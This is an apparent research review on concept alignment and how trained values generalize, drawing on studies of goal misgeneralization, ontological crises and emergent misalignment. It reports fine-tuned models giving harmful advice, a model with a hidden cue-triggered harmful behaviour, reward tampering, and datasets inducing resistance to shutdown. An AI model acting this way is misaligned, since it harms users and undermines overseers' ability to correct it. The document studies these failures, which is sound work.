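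## The argument that shared values require shared concepts

Learners that agree about most things can still draw a category's boundary in different places. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people have to deal with such differences before they can give an AI system human values. In one of their examples, an adult pours equal amounts of juice into a tall thin glass and a short wide one, and a young child who watches still believes that the tall glass holds more. The two may both want fair shares and still quarrel, because they disagree about which shares are equal. Concept alignment is agreement about what concepts apply to, and the adult and child lack it even if they share the value of fairness. Alignment research has paid little attention to this side of the problem. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* argues that such research rarely even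 defines values.

### Four premises

The argument can be set out as follows.

1. A value applies to cases through concepts. "Do not harm people" covers whatever its holder counts as a person and as harm.
2. The cases in a system's training leave the extension of those concepts open.
3. The system will meet new cases on which its boundary and the human boundary differ.
4. In those cases, the system acts on its own boundary.

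Let $C$ be the set of things people count as persons, $\hat{C}$ the set the system counts, and $D$ the cases in its training. The worry is that

$$C \cap D = \hat{C} \cap D \quad\text{but}\quad C \neq \hat{C}.$$

The system then passes every test drawn from $D$, and breaks the rule the first time it meets someone who is in $C$ but not in $\hat{C}$.

A designer could try to avoid concepts by defining the goal in terms of the system's own inputs, such as a high number on a reward channel. The possible inputs stay the same whatever the system comes to believe about the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers this option, which Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI uses, and finds it unsatisfactory. People care about what the agent does to the world, and the number is only a proxy for that, so the agent may tamper with whatever produces the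 number. A system trained on thousands of approved actions, with no stated rule, would still have to treat each new action as more like some of those than others, which already amounts to drawing a boundary. If "concept" means only such a boundary, the premise is hard to deny. A concept in this sense doesn't require the system to have a word for harm or a separate part that represents it.

The claim that training leaves open which things a word applies to goes back to Quine. In his example, a linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal stage of a rabbit", and more pointing won't settle which. The natural objection is that language models learn from far more than pointing, including novels, court judgments and arguments about hard cases, which rule out many odd readings.

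More varied data do help. CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the standard training levels, the coin is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirmed an earlier finding that an agent trained this way learns to run to the end of the level and typically ignores a coin in the middle. When the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, this modest variety was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins wherever they were. However, the researchers knew what to vary because they already knew that the coin and the end of the level coincided. Nobody has a list of everything that coincides with harm in human-written text, and text can record only the distinctions people have had some reason to draw.

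Learners might also converge on the same concepts, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, and their boundaries would then seldom differ. But even rare differences may matter over many cases. If two boundaries disagree on one case in a thousand, the chance of at least one disagreement among $n$ independent cases is $1 - 0.999^n$, which is 63% after 1,000 cases and 99% after 5,000. Most of these disagreements would probably be trivial, so they are a concern only if some are harmful.

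A system that searches for the best way to reach a goal can also steer towards unusual cases, rather than meeting them at random. *Beyond the human training distribution* describes an imagined AI chief executive that learns from examples of good and bad decisions, then tries something much stranger than any of them. People may have no preferences about such a plan, not even vague ones. In that case, there is no human boundary for the system's boundary to conflict with yet.

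### Deferring to someone else's concept

The premise that a system acts on its own boundary is the weakest of the four. An English visitor to New York knows that "chips" there means crisps, and can use the word that way when ordering without giving up the English meaning. A system could likewise have its own way of sorting things, represent the human way separately, and act on the human one.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) built a small version of such a system in *CoinRun*. Their agent trained on levels with the coin at the far right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and an algorithm compared what the agent saw with the training levels. The algorithm produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand side and getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by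 looking at one picture for each. After that single choice, the agent practised in the new levels with the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps right at random | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Two hypotheses, pursues the average of both | 65.4% |
| Two hypotheses, one answer from a person | 71.7% |

The agent that got an answer turned back for coins it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. Some of the improvement could have come from practice in the new levels, which the standard agent didn't have. A fairer comparison would have included an agent that practised in those levels on the wrong hypothesis.

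The experiment shows that a system can act on a human distinction that its training left open. But one of the system's two hypotheses happened to be right, and the person could see the difference at a glance. A system can't ask about a distinction it hasn't identified. If none of its hypotheses allows that a bus ticket might be a keepsake, it will have no reason to check with the resident before throwing the ticket away.

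Requiring shared concepts is therefore too strong. A system could manage with concepts of its own if it also represented people's concepts accurately and could tell when it was unsure of them. One obvious way to learn those concepts is from what people do.

### Alice and the bakery

Inferring what someone wants from their behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. The observer sees a path $\zeta$ and asks which reward function $R$, meaning which assignment of value to outcomes, would best explain it:

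$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R).$$

To work out $P(\zeta \mid R)$, the observer normally assumes that the person knows how the environment works and plans almost perfectly. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when this assumption is false. Someone who doesn't know what a bike lane is may stand in one while waiting to cross. An observer who assumes the person knows could conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

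Their main example is Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery stands in a courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice takes every building for an obstacle, so she goes to the restaurant. Rane and colleagues call her simplified picture of the city a construal, $\tilde{T}$, as distinct from $T$, the way the city really works. Their remedy is to infer the construal and the reward together:

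$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T}).$$

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an observer watches Alice choose between a bakery and a restaurant on three days. On one day the bakery is reachable by the street, and she goes there. On the other two it is reachable only through an unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose also that either place could be her favourite, and that she picks her favourite 90% of the time when both seem reachable.

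Two observers see her take the same three walks. The first assumes that she knows about the buildings, compares $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.009$ for the bakery with $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.081$ for the restaurant, and gives the bakery a 10% chance of being her favourite. The second thinks it equally likely that she doesn't know. If she doesn't, her two visits to the restaurant are no evidence of her preference, because she thought it was the only place she could reach. This possibility adds 0.9 to the bakery's total and 0.1 to the restaurant's, which raises the bakery's chance to $0.909/1.090$, or 83%.

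Rane and colleagues simulated this with mazes in which a walker could pass through some squares of each block. They compared a program that inferred only the walker's rewards with one that also inferred whether the walker knew about the passable squares. The programs did about equally well when the walker knew. When the walker didn't know and its preferred goal was usually out of reach, the first program confidently picked the wrong goal, while the second picked the right one.

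They also give a general bound on the damage. Let the gap be the difference in performance, on the real task, between a learner that ignores construals and one that models them. Then

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)\rVert_1,$$

where $\gamma$ is how much a reward counts compared with the same reward one step sooner, $|R|_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward, and the last term is the largest mismatch between what an action $a$ really does in a situation $s$ and what the person expects it to do. Rane and colleagues conclude that the risk grows rapidly with any of these.

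The bound limits how large the gap can be, but it doesn't show that gaps that large occur. In Alice's case it adds nothing. Her belief that an open door is locked gives a mismatch of 2, the highest possible value, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 180. Total discounted reward in that setting always lies between −10 and 10, so the gap can't exceed 20 anyway. The simulations are better evidence that ignoring construals leads to mistakes about values.

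People seem to make the joint inference without being taught the mathematics. One hundred participants watched the same walks and judged what each walker knew and preferred. In three of the four scenarios, 98 or 99% of them identified the preferred goal. Only 70% did in the hard scenario, where the walker missed the openings and mostly ended up at the less attractive goal. Participants' judgments correlated at 0.970 with the joint program and at 0.757 with the other program, though each correlation is based on only four points.

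The instructions had told participants that walkers might overlook the openings and therefore think a goal was inaccessible, so the experiment shows only that most people can use this possibility once they are told about it. The researchers gave the joint program similar help by writing in the two construals it had to choose between. In a real city, a person's concepts could differ from the observer's in countless ways, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-written list would not be enough.

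### What infants expect someone to like

An observer that knows what someone chose must still work out what else the choice applies to. *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* (Liu and Sun, 2018) found that infants of about thirteen months already extend preferences selectively. Thirty infants in Shanghai repeatedly watched an actor look at two unfamiliar objects, pick one up and say that she or he liked it. The objects then changed colour and swapped places. The infants saw the same actor, and later a new one, choose each object in turn. A second experiment, with another 30 infants, left out some questions the actors had asked the first group. The table gives the average total looking times in seconds.

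| Choice | Exp. 1, same actor | Exp. 1, new actor | Exp. 2, same actor | Exp. 2, new actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked shape, new colour | 15.2 | 14.7 | 29.2 | 27.6 |
| Other shape | 27.9 | 13.7 | 35.5 | 27.4 |

The infants looked longer when the original actor switched to the other shape, as if they had expected the preference to carry over to the recoloured object. They showed no such expectation about the new actor. In the first experiment, when the original actor asked "Which one do I like?", infants looked at the object with the liked shape for 6.4 seconds and at the other for 1.2. When the new actor asked, the looking times did not reliably differ.

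Liu and Sun tested whether infants could see the change of colour, since the first group might have missed it, taken the two objects for one, and generalized nothing. They showed another 24 infants the original object beside a recoloured copy, and had the actor ask the same question. These infants looked longer at the original (5.1 seconds compared with 3.0), so they could tell the two apart.

The first experiment gives good evidence that infants treat preferences as personal, but the evidence from the second is weaker. In the second, infants looked longer at the other shape overall, but there was no reliable sign that this depended on which actor made the choice. The objects were also unfamiliar and matched in shape, so "kind" here may mean only "same shape".

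The result still illustrates how applying a preference depends on concepts. Here, one concept determines which objects count as the same sort of thing, and another determines whose preference it is. A robot that learned from one resident to save old letters would need both to save that resident's other old letters without assuming that the neighbour wants hers kept.

### When a better model leaves a goal undefined

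A system can also start with the concepts someone used to define its goal and later replace them. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states an agent uses to model the world. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its designer has defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms. The agent then predicts better but can't tell which states satisfy its goal.

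De Blanc's proposal is to translate the goal. If $U$ assigns values to the states of the old model, and $\varphi$ matches each state $s'$ of the new model with old states $s$, each with some probability, then the new values are

$$U'(s') = \sum_s \varphi(s \mid s')\,U(s).$$

A program finds $\varphi$ by searching for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce, as accurately as possible, the other's predictions about the effects of actions and what the agent will see.

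In the worked example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. After ten runs, the program's best translation matched each end with the same end and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old middle ones. The right-hand end therefore gets a value of 1 and every other place gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

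This translation works because the goal was at an end, and the agent can recognize the ends. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left because there was a light switch there. The same translation would give the new middle place a value of about 0.5, even though the agent either can reach the switch from there or can't. The translation depends only on how places connect and what the agent sees in them, so the reason for the goal can't affect it. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

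### When correlated features come apart

Stuart Armstrong's term "model splintering" covers a wider range of cases, including those in which the world changes and not just someone's theory of it. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart went together with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Heart surgery made it possible for a patient's heart to stop without the other two following. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for killing patients who were out of bed the next day.

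Franklin and colleagues hold that every concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of correlated features, so any of them can splinter. This claim is too strong for gold if, as Kripke argued, its atomic number settles what it is. It is more plausible for "person" and "harm", which have no such test. When a concept that splinters is part of a goal, they call this value splintering. For example, someone might tell an AI to reduce carbon dioxide as measured by a network of sensors. The readings match the amount of gas until the AI can interfere with the sensors.

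One proposed remedy is concept extrapolation, which extends a concept to new circumstances while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. But it is hard to say which part of the meaning to preserve. When stopped hearts and permanent unresponsiveness no longer always occurred together, people could have kept either as the mark of death. They kept the one that fits what people fear about dying. That choice depended on why death matters, so counting how many of the old features remained would not have led to it.

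In the CoinRun experiment, a person made the corresponding choice at a glance. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes a more ambitious aim, an AI that checks with people at first but continues alone once they can no longer guide it. After that, nobody could tell whether the AI had extended the concept as they would have wished.

### Boundaries that people dispute

All of this assumes there is a human boundary to match. In 2026 people argued publicly about whether AI systems fall inside such a boundary. On 8 October, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules on abusive behaviour toward the company's models, in force from 12 November. The rules prohibit sustained and needless cruelty, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026). The policy doesn't explicitly mention the models' welfare, but in February chief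 executive Dario Amodei had said the company did not know whether its models were conscious.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, takes the opposite view in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). He writes that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer" and argues that consciousness probably arises only in living things, which have to keep themselves alive. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly concludes that there is no need to worry about AI agents suffering, since they have no drive to maintain themselves. Suleyman also warns that a system trained to believe it might have rights could be impossible to control. The dispute continued in December, when TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) covered another interview in which he criticized Anthropic.

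Only some of these arguments concern the boundary. If Suleyman is right about control, that is a reason not to train a model to think it has rights, whether or not the model can suffer. The argument from biology does concern the boundary, and it depends on an unsettled scientific question.

A learner could not settle the matter by asking the model. Suleyman points out that Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, so Claude saying it is uncertain is no evidence either way. He is right about those statements, but this leaves open whether the model has experiences.

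A system that deferred to "the human concept" of who can be wronged would therefore have to choose whose concept to apply, just as a learner must when its annotators disagree about hate speech. People can sometimes agree on a rule without agreeing on who can be wronged. For example, Jackson Stakeman, a manager at an AI services company, told AFP that the question of consciousness is "a trap" and that the policy is justified because AI systems reflect what people put into them.

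Where no such agreement exists, people rely on procedures. Rane and colleagues' *Concept Alignment* mentions elections and courts, which change the practical limits of shared values case by case. A system could follow the current result of such a procedure, but it would have to allow for later changes to that result.

### Understanding without caring

In this argument, shared or accurately represented concepts are necessary for shared values but not sufficient. A confidence trickster needs an accurate concept of trust, and knowing exactly which acts betray trust makes the trickster more effective without making them more honest. Likewise, a system could draw the boundary of "harm" just where people do and still give harm no weight in its decisions.

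*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives one reason to expect that machines can share our concepts without sharing our values. An animal's sense of good and bad develops from what it needs to stay alive, whereas a language model learns about values from texts and human feedback. A model could therefore describe hunger accurately without having anything like the motive that hunger gives an animal. But this difference in origin doesn't rule out that training could produce a reliable disposition to avoid harm, and only experiments on trained models can settle whether it does.

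The standard CoinRun agent may have run past the coin because its network did not distinguish coins from the rest of the scenery. Or the network may have distinguished them, but nothing in training had made the difference matter. A probe might show which explanation is right. If it could read the coin's position from the network while the agent ran by, a better concept of a coin would not have made the agent stop.

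## Experiments on how trained values spread to new cases

Langosco, Koch and colleagues described four kinds of game-playing agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), including the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. They use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in new circumstances but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The table shows what they changed between training and test.

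| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | the coin is at the far right | the coin can be anywhere | ran to the right |
| Maze with cheese | the cheese is in the top right corner | the cheese can be anywhere | went to the top right corner |
| Maze with coloured shapes | the goal is a yellow line, placed at random | there is a red line and a yellow gem | went to the gem 89% of the time |
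| Keys and chests | chests outnumber keys two to one | keys outnumber chests two to one | collected every key before opening the remaining chests |

Weak training does not explain these results well. The agents still avoided obstacles and found their way, and more levels of the same kind would have rewarded both goals equally. In CoinRun, a simpler goal, moving right, explains the behaviour well. The agent missed the moved coin somewhat less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so its network probably registered coins. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

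The maze with coloured shapes is a better example of a mismatched boundary. The agent had learned to reach a yellow line, and it extended that goal to new objects by colour, whereas a two-year-old who had learned a name for an object would probably extend the name by shape. The line was placed at random, so its position could not have misled the agent. Colour may also be simpler for a network to detect than shape, but in that case learning the simpler goal and drawing a different boundary are the same thing.

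### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the results of this training. The effect did not appear when the training code was secure or, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes, when the code was insecure but the examples presented it as educational.

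The code in the educational control was also insecure, so what spread was not a habit of writing faulty code. The model seems to have grouped the examples by something like the intent behind them, since giving someone faulty code without a warning harms them, unlike giving it to a student who asked for it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each kind, they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers, and then asked it 44 questions such as "I need money, and quick." A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Wrong answers in every field produced broad misalignment, but correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment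 than obviously wrong ones.

The size of the effect varies widely. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and others got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with 14 billion weights, while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. But *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that within the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, training on insecure code had the effect only in versions specialized for programming. It also notes that some tests can overstate the spread. For example, one standard question is how to make a quick buck, and a model trained on risky financial advice can answer it badly without leaving its training topic.

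*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had shifted.

The effect also occurs outside experiments. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a set of business-skills examples had made its model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The problem was discovered only after release.

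### Is the change shallow?

Two of Wang and colleagues' results count against the rival explanation that safety training is weak, so any further training wears it away and lets harmful answers through. Training on correct answers in the same fields did not cause misalignment, and a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became broadly misaligned in much the same way as the safety-trained version when trained on incorrect answers.

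Other results do suggest that the change is shallow. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misaligned answers, and a similar amount of correct health advice left 0.5% of answers misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first needed only about 40 examples of safe financial advice to realign their model, and later harmful training could not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and harmful training could misalign the model again. They used one model and mostly one topic, but their result makes it harder to tell how much of a quick recovery comes from the content of the corrections.

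A model that has recovered on ordinary tests may have learned to behave well only in some contexts, with the harmful behaviour remaining in others. *Conditional misalignment* found that after countermeasures such as further training on harmless data, models could appear normal but still give harmful answers when a question contained cues from the original training.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a model with an even stranger boundary. In training, it added something toxic to about 30% of its fish recipes and kept its other recipes harmless. It then gave dangerous advice on other subjects when the question mentioned something related to the sea. Someone who caught a cook poisoning the fish would worry about the cook's other dishes, but probably not about the cook's advice on sailing. The harmless recipes showed that the behaviour didn't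 apply to all recipes, and the model extended it to questions involving the sea instead. A harmful character may explain why the advice was dangerous, but not why mentioning the sea prompted it.

A model that is trained on bad car advice and then recommends bank robbery has connected two things that people also connect. It would have had less reason to do so if it had no general concept of harm. The mismatch is in how widely the model applied the lesson of its training, not in its concept of harm. Emergent misalignment therefore looks more like the case of the confidence trickster, who understands harm but doesn't care about it, than like a failure to recognize harm.

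### Old names for birds

Betley and others reported a related result later in 2025. They trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as though it were the nineteenth century. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors* describes a similar case in which a model was trained only to answer numbers with place names, such as "Danzig", the German name for Gdańsk. The model began to bring up German nationalism and Germany's imperial and Nazi past, although none of the training text was nationalist.

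The bird examples fit at least two rules: use old names for birds, or answer every question as someone from the nineteenth century would. The model seems to have grouped its training answers by the kind of person who would give them rather than by subject.

With the Dalmatians, each further example favoured the narrower concept, but only because someone had picked the examples to illustrate a word. Fine-tuning normally scores a model on its answers and not on which questions come up. If $x_i$ are the questions, $y_i$ the answers and $h$ a candidate rule, a learner that follows the same reasoning would compute

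$$P(h \mid \text{data}) \propto P(h)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, h).$$

Both rules predict the same old names in reply to questions about birds, so the product is about the same for both, however many birds the training covers. The choice between them therefore depends on $P(h)$, which stands for how readily the model could adopt each rule before this training. A model trained on a lot of nineteenth-century prose may adopt the period voice more readily than a list of exceptions for birds. A network doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but the calculation shows why adding more birds need not teach the model to limit the period voice to birds, while adding a few modern answers to questions on other subjects could.

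A change of character therefore explains this result better than a mistaken concept of a bird does. A partial loss of earlier training would not explain why the model sounds like the nineteenth century in particular.

Ye and colleagues used a program to look for more data of this kind. It searched for small sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers that would produce one of eight unrelated behaviours, including a nineteenth-century voice, in a model with 1.7 billion weights, and it found 6,575. When they trained five other models on these sets, 72% of the sets had the intended effect on all five, as did 85% of those for the nineteenth-century voice. The groupings behind these effects must therefore be fairly common among language models, at least within the two families tested.

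People find the effects hard to predict. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read some of the data and tried to pick a behaviour it would produce. They were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, though much of its success came from naming resistance to shutdown, which 67% of these datasets produced. Ye and colleagues think that fine-tuning on their datasets makes a model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the original model often met with disclaimers or stock refusals. This behaviour may therefore be better explained by the erosion of earlier training. The effects were also often modest, and some did not reappear when the training was repeated.

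### Features for a harmful character

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify 2.1 million features at a middle layer, and found the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice. They added each of these features in turn to the original model's representations and measured how often its answers became harmful. One of the ten features with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on text quoting morally questionable characters. It is also active on prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by asking it to play a role.

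Raising this feature's activity made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers in the style of a comically evil character. Lowering it in the misaligned models suppressed their harmful answers. The second result matters more because many changes can make a model behave badly, but lowering a feature should help only if the misaligned model depends on it or on something closely connected. Changes in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison.

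The feature sometimes became more active before behaviour changed. When 5% of the training examples were malicious code or bad health advice, its activity had already risen substantially, but the misalignment score was still zero. Harmful answers appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. A separate experiment on OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, gave more direct evidence of a character. After training that rewarded insecure code, the model's reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

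Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Raising a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering the other way brought misaligned models back almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A model may therefore have learned from fiction that people who do one kind of harm also do others.

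*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues against the idea that the model switches to an evil character. The researchers compared the internal directions that separate harmful from harmless answers in models trained on different data. The directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), while those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice even made it more harmful. Rewriting advice as computer functions that return the same advice, or making similar format changes, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

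These results rule out a single evil character that every kind of bad data brings out in full. They fit better with Wang and colleagues' finding that several features matter and that different data activate different ones. For example, the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm produced factual errors. The model trained on insecure code had the most unusual pattern. "Character" is then a convenient name for a group of behaviours that often occur together in text, and the boundaries of that group can be unclear, like those of any other kind.

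### Human-like similarity and the learning of values

In the experiments on language models, the model's concepts, its inclinations and its training all interact. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) isolated the effect of concepts by giving simple learners different notions of similarity and keeping everything else the same.

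The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Pay for a nice cup of coffee at the local cafe." Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness, with 20 people per scale. The researchers also took similarity scores for the same pairs from 20 language models. Each learner used one model's similarity scores. It learned the human ratings by choosing among 25 of the actions and receiving a score for each choice, then had to choose among the other 25 without feedback.

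In the paper's theoretical version, the learner predicts the values of new actions as

$$\hat{y}_{\text{new}} = K_*^\top K^{-1}\, y_{\text{old}},$$

where $y_{\text{old}}$ contains the values it has learned, $K$ the similarities among the old actions, and $K_*$ the similarities between old and new ones. Suppose it knows that stealing the quarter is worth −40 and paying for the coffee +30, and treats these two as unrelated. The new action is refusing to pay a taxi driver. A learner that puts its similarity to stealing at 0.8 and to buying coffee at 0.2 predicts $0.8 \times (-40) + 0.2 \times 30 = -26$. One that notices mainly the word "pay", with similarities of 0.1 and 0.7, predicts +17. Both have learned the same values for the old actions.

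Learners with more human-like similarity scores generally chose better among the new actions. The table shows the correlation between how human-like the scores were and the average rating of the chosen actions. Wynn and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for similarities among the old actions and for similarities between old and new actions.

| Scale | Similarity among old actions | Similarity between old and new |
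|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | −0.48 | −0.06 |

For the first nine scales, the most important factor was whether the learner related new cases to old ones as people do, as the theory predicted. Difficulty was the exception, perhaps because people differ in what they find hard.

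How much human-like similarity helped depended on the value being learned. As a control, Wynn and colleagues built a learner that judged actions similar if their descriptions were about equally long. When learning morality, it chose actions rated below 50 about 438 times in 1,000 on the new set, compared with 18 times for a learner with the human similarities. When learning to value description length, it did better than the human-like learner during training, with an average score of 80.4 against 70.2. On new actions it scored slightly lower, 44.3 against 48.3, which the researchers attribute to an unlucky division of the actions in some runs.

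A mismatched boundary explains these results better than the rival explanations do, because the learners had no character to adopt and all received the same training. The researchers also gradually moved each model's similarities towards the human ones, and every model's performance improved, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between models. But people rating how similar two actions are may already be considering whether both are wrong, so their ratings may contain part of the answer. The experiment also used only 50 actions, and all the ratings came from English-speaking Americans. When nine language models did the morality task directly, most made almost no bad choices, and the correlation between performance and human-like similarity was only 0.1.

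### Predicting the spread in advance

Wynn and colleagues measured similarity before observing how a value generalized. Two studies from 2026 come close to doing the same for fine-tuned language models.

Li and colleagues took 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful training, they measured how far the model's representation of each question was from the average representation of the training questions. They then trained the model and had another model score how harmful its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, so the trained models tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data. In models without the harmful training, the correlation was −0.07. When the researchers instead instructed a model to act as a harmful character, distance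 made no difference.

This is good evidence that the spread follows a pattern that researchers could measure beforehand. The figure probably overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, since the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer that worked best. For three of the four kinds of data, the nearer questions were also more open-ended, which may leave more room for a harmful answer. For the fourth, insecure code, the nearer questions were not more open-ended, so this can't explain the correlation.

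Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, predicted how far a behaviour would spread from how well a model had learned it. They fine-tuned five models on harmful advice or on flattery, and compared the rate of the behaviour on the training topic, $p_{\text{in}}$, with the rate on another topic, $p_{\text{out}}$. The rates approximately followed

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

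where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The slope $\beta$ shows how strongly the behaviour spreads. Suppose 50% harmful answers on medicine go with 16% on home repairs. If the medical rate then rises to 84%, the rate on repairs rises to about 36% with a slope of 0.63, but only to 26% with a slope of 0.37. Those were the slopes when the researchers trained only the first three layers and only the last three.

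Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line. Weaker training reduced the spread mainly by teaching the behaviour less well, so weak training can't be why harmful advice spreads. The line also made useful predictions for models that the researchers had left out when fitting it, explaining a median of about 67% of the variation for harmful advice and 94% for flattery.

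Flattery spread almost completely, with nearly equal rates on old and new topics, as one would expect if the model had become a general flatterer. Harmful advice spread less evenly, which fits better with a behaviour that weakens as cases become less like the training cases. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tried to control the spread by changing representations first. It moved the persona a model adopts under a special opening instruction closer to the model's default persona. What the model later learned under that instruction spread more widely.

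None of these experiments on language models located a model's boundary for a concept such as harm or person and then tested whether a newly trained value stopped applying there. Measuring distance from the training data doesn't test this, because two questions can be equally far from the data and lie on opposite sides of a boundary. In Shepard and Kannappan's small network, a new response dropped more sharply at an old boundary. A comparable test on a language model would use pairs of questions equally far from the training data, one on each side of an existing boundary, and check whether the trained behaviour differs between them.
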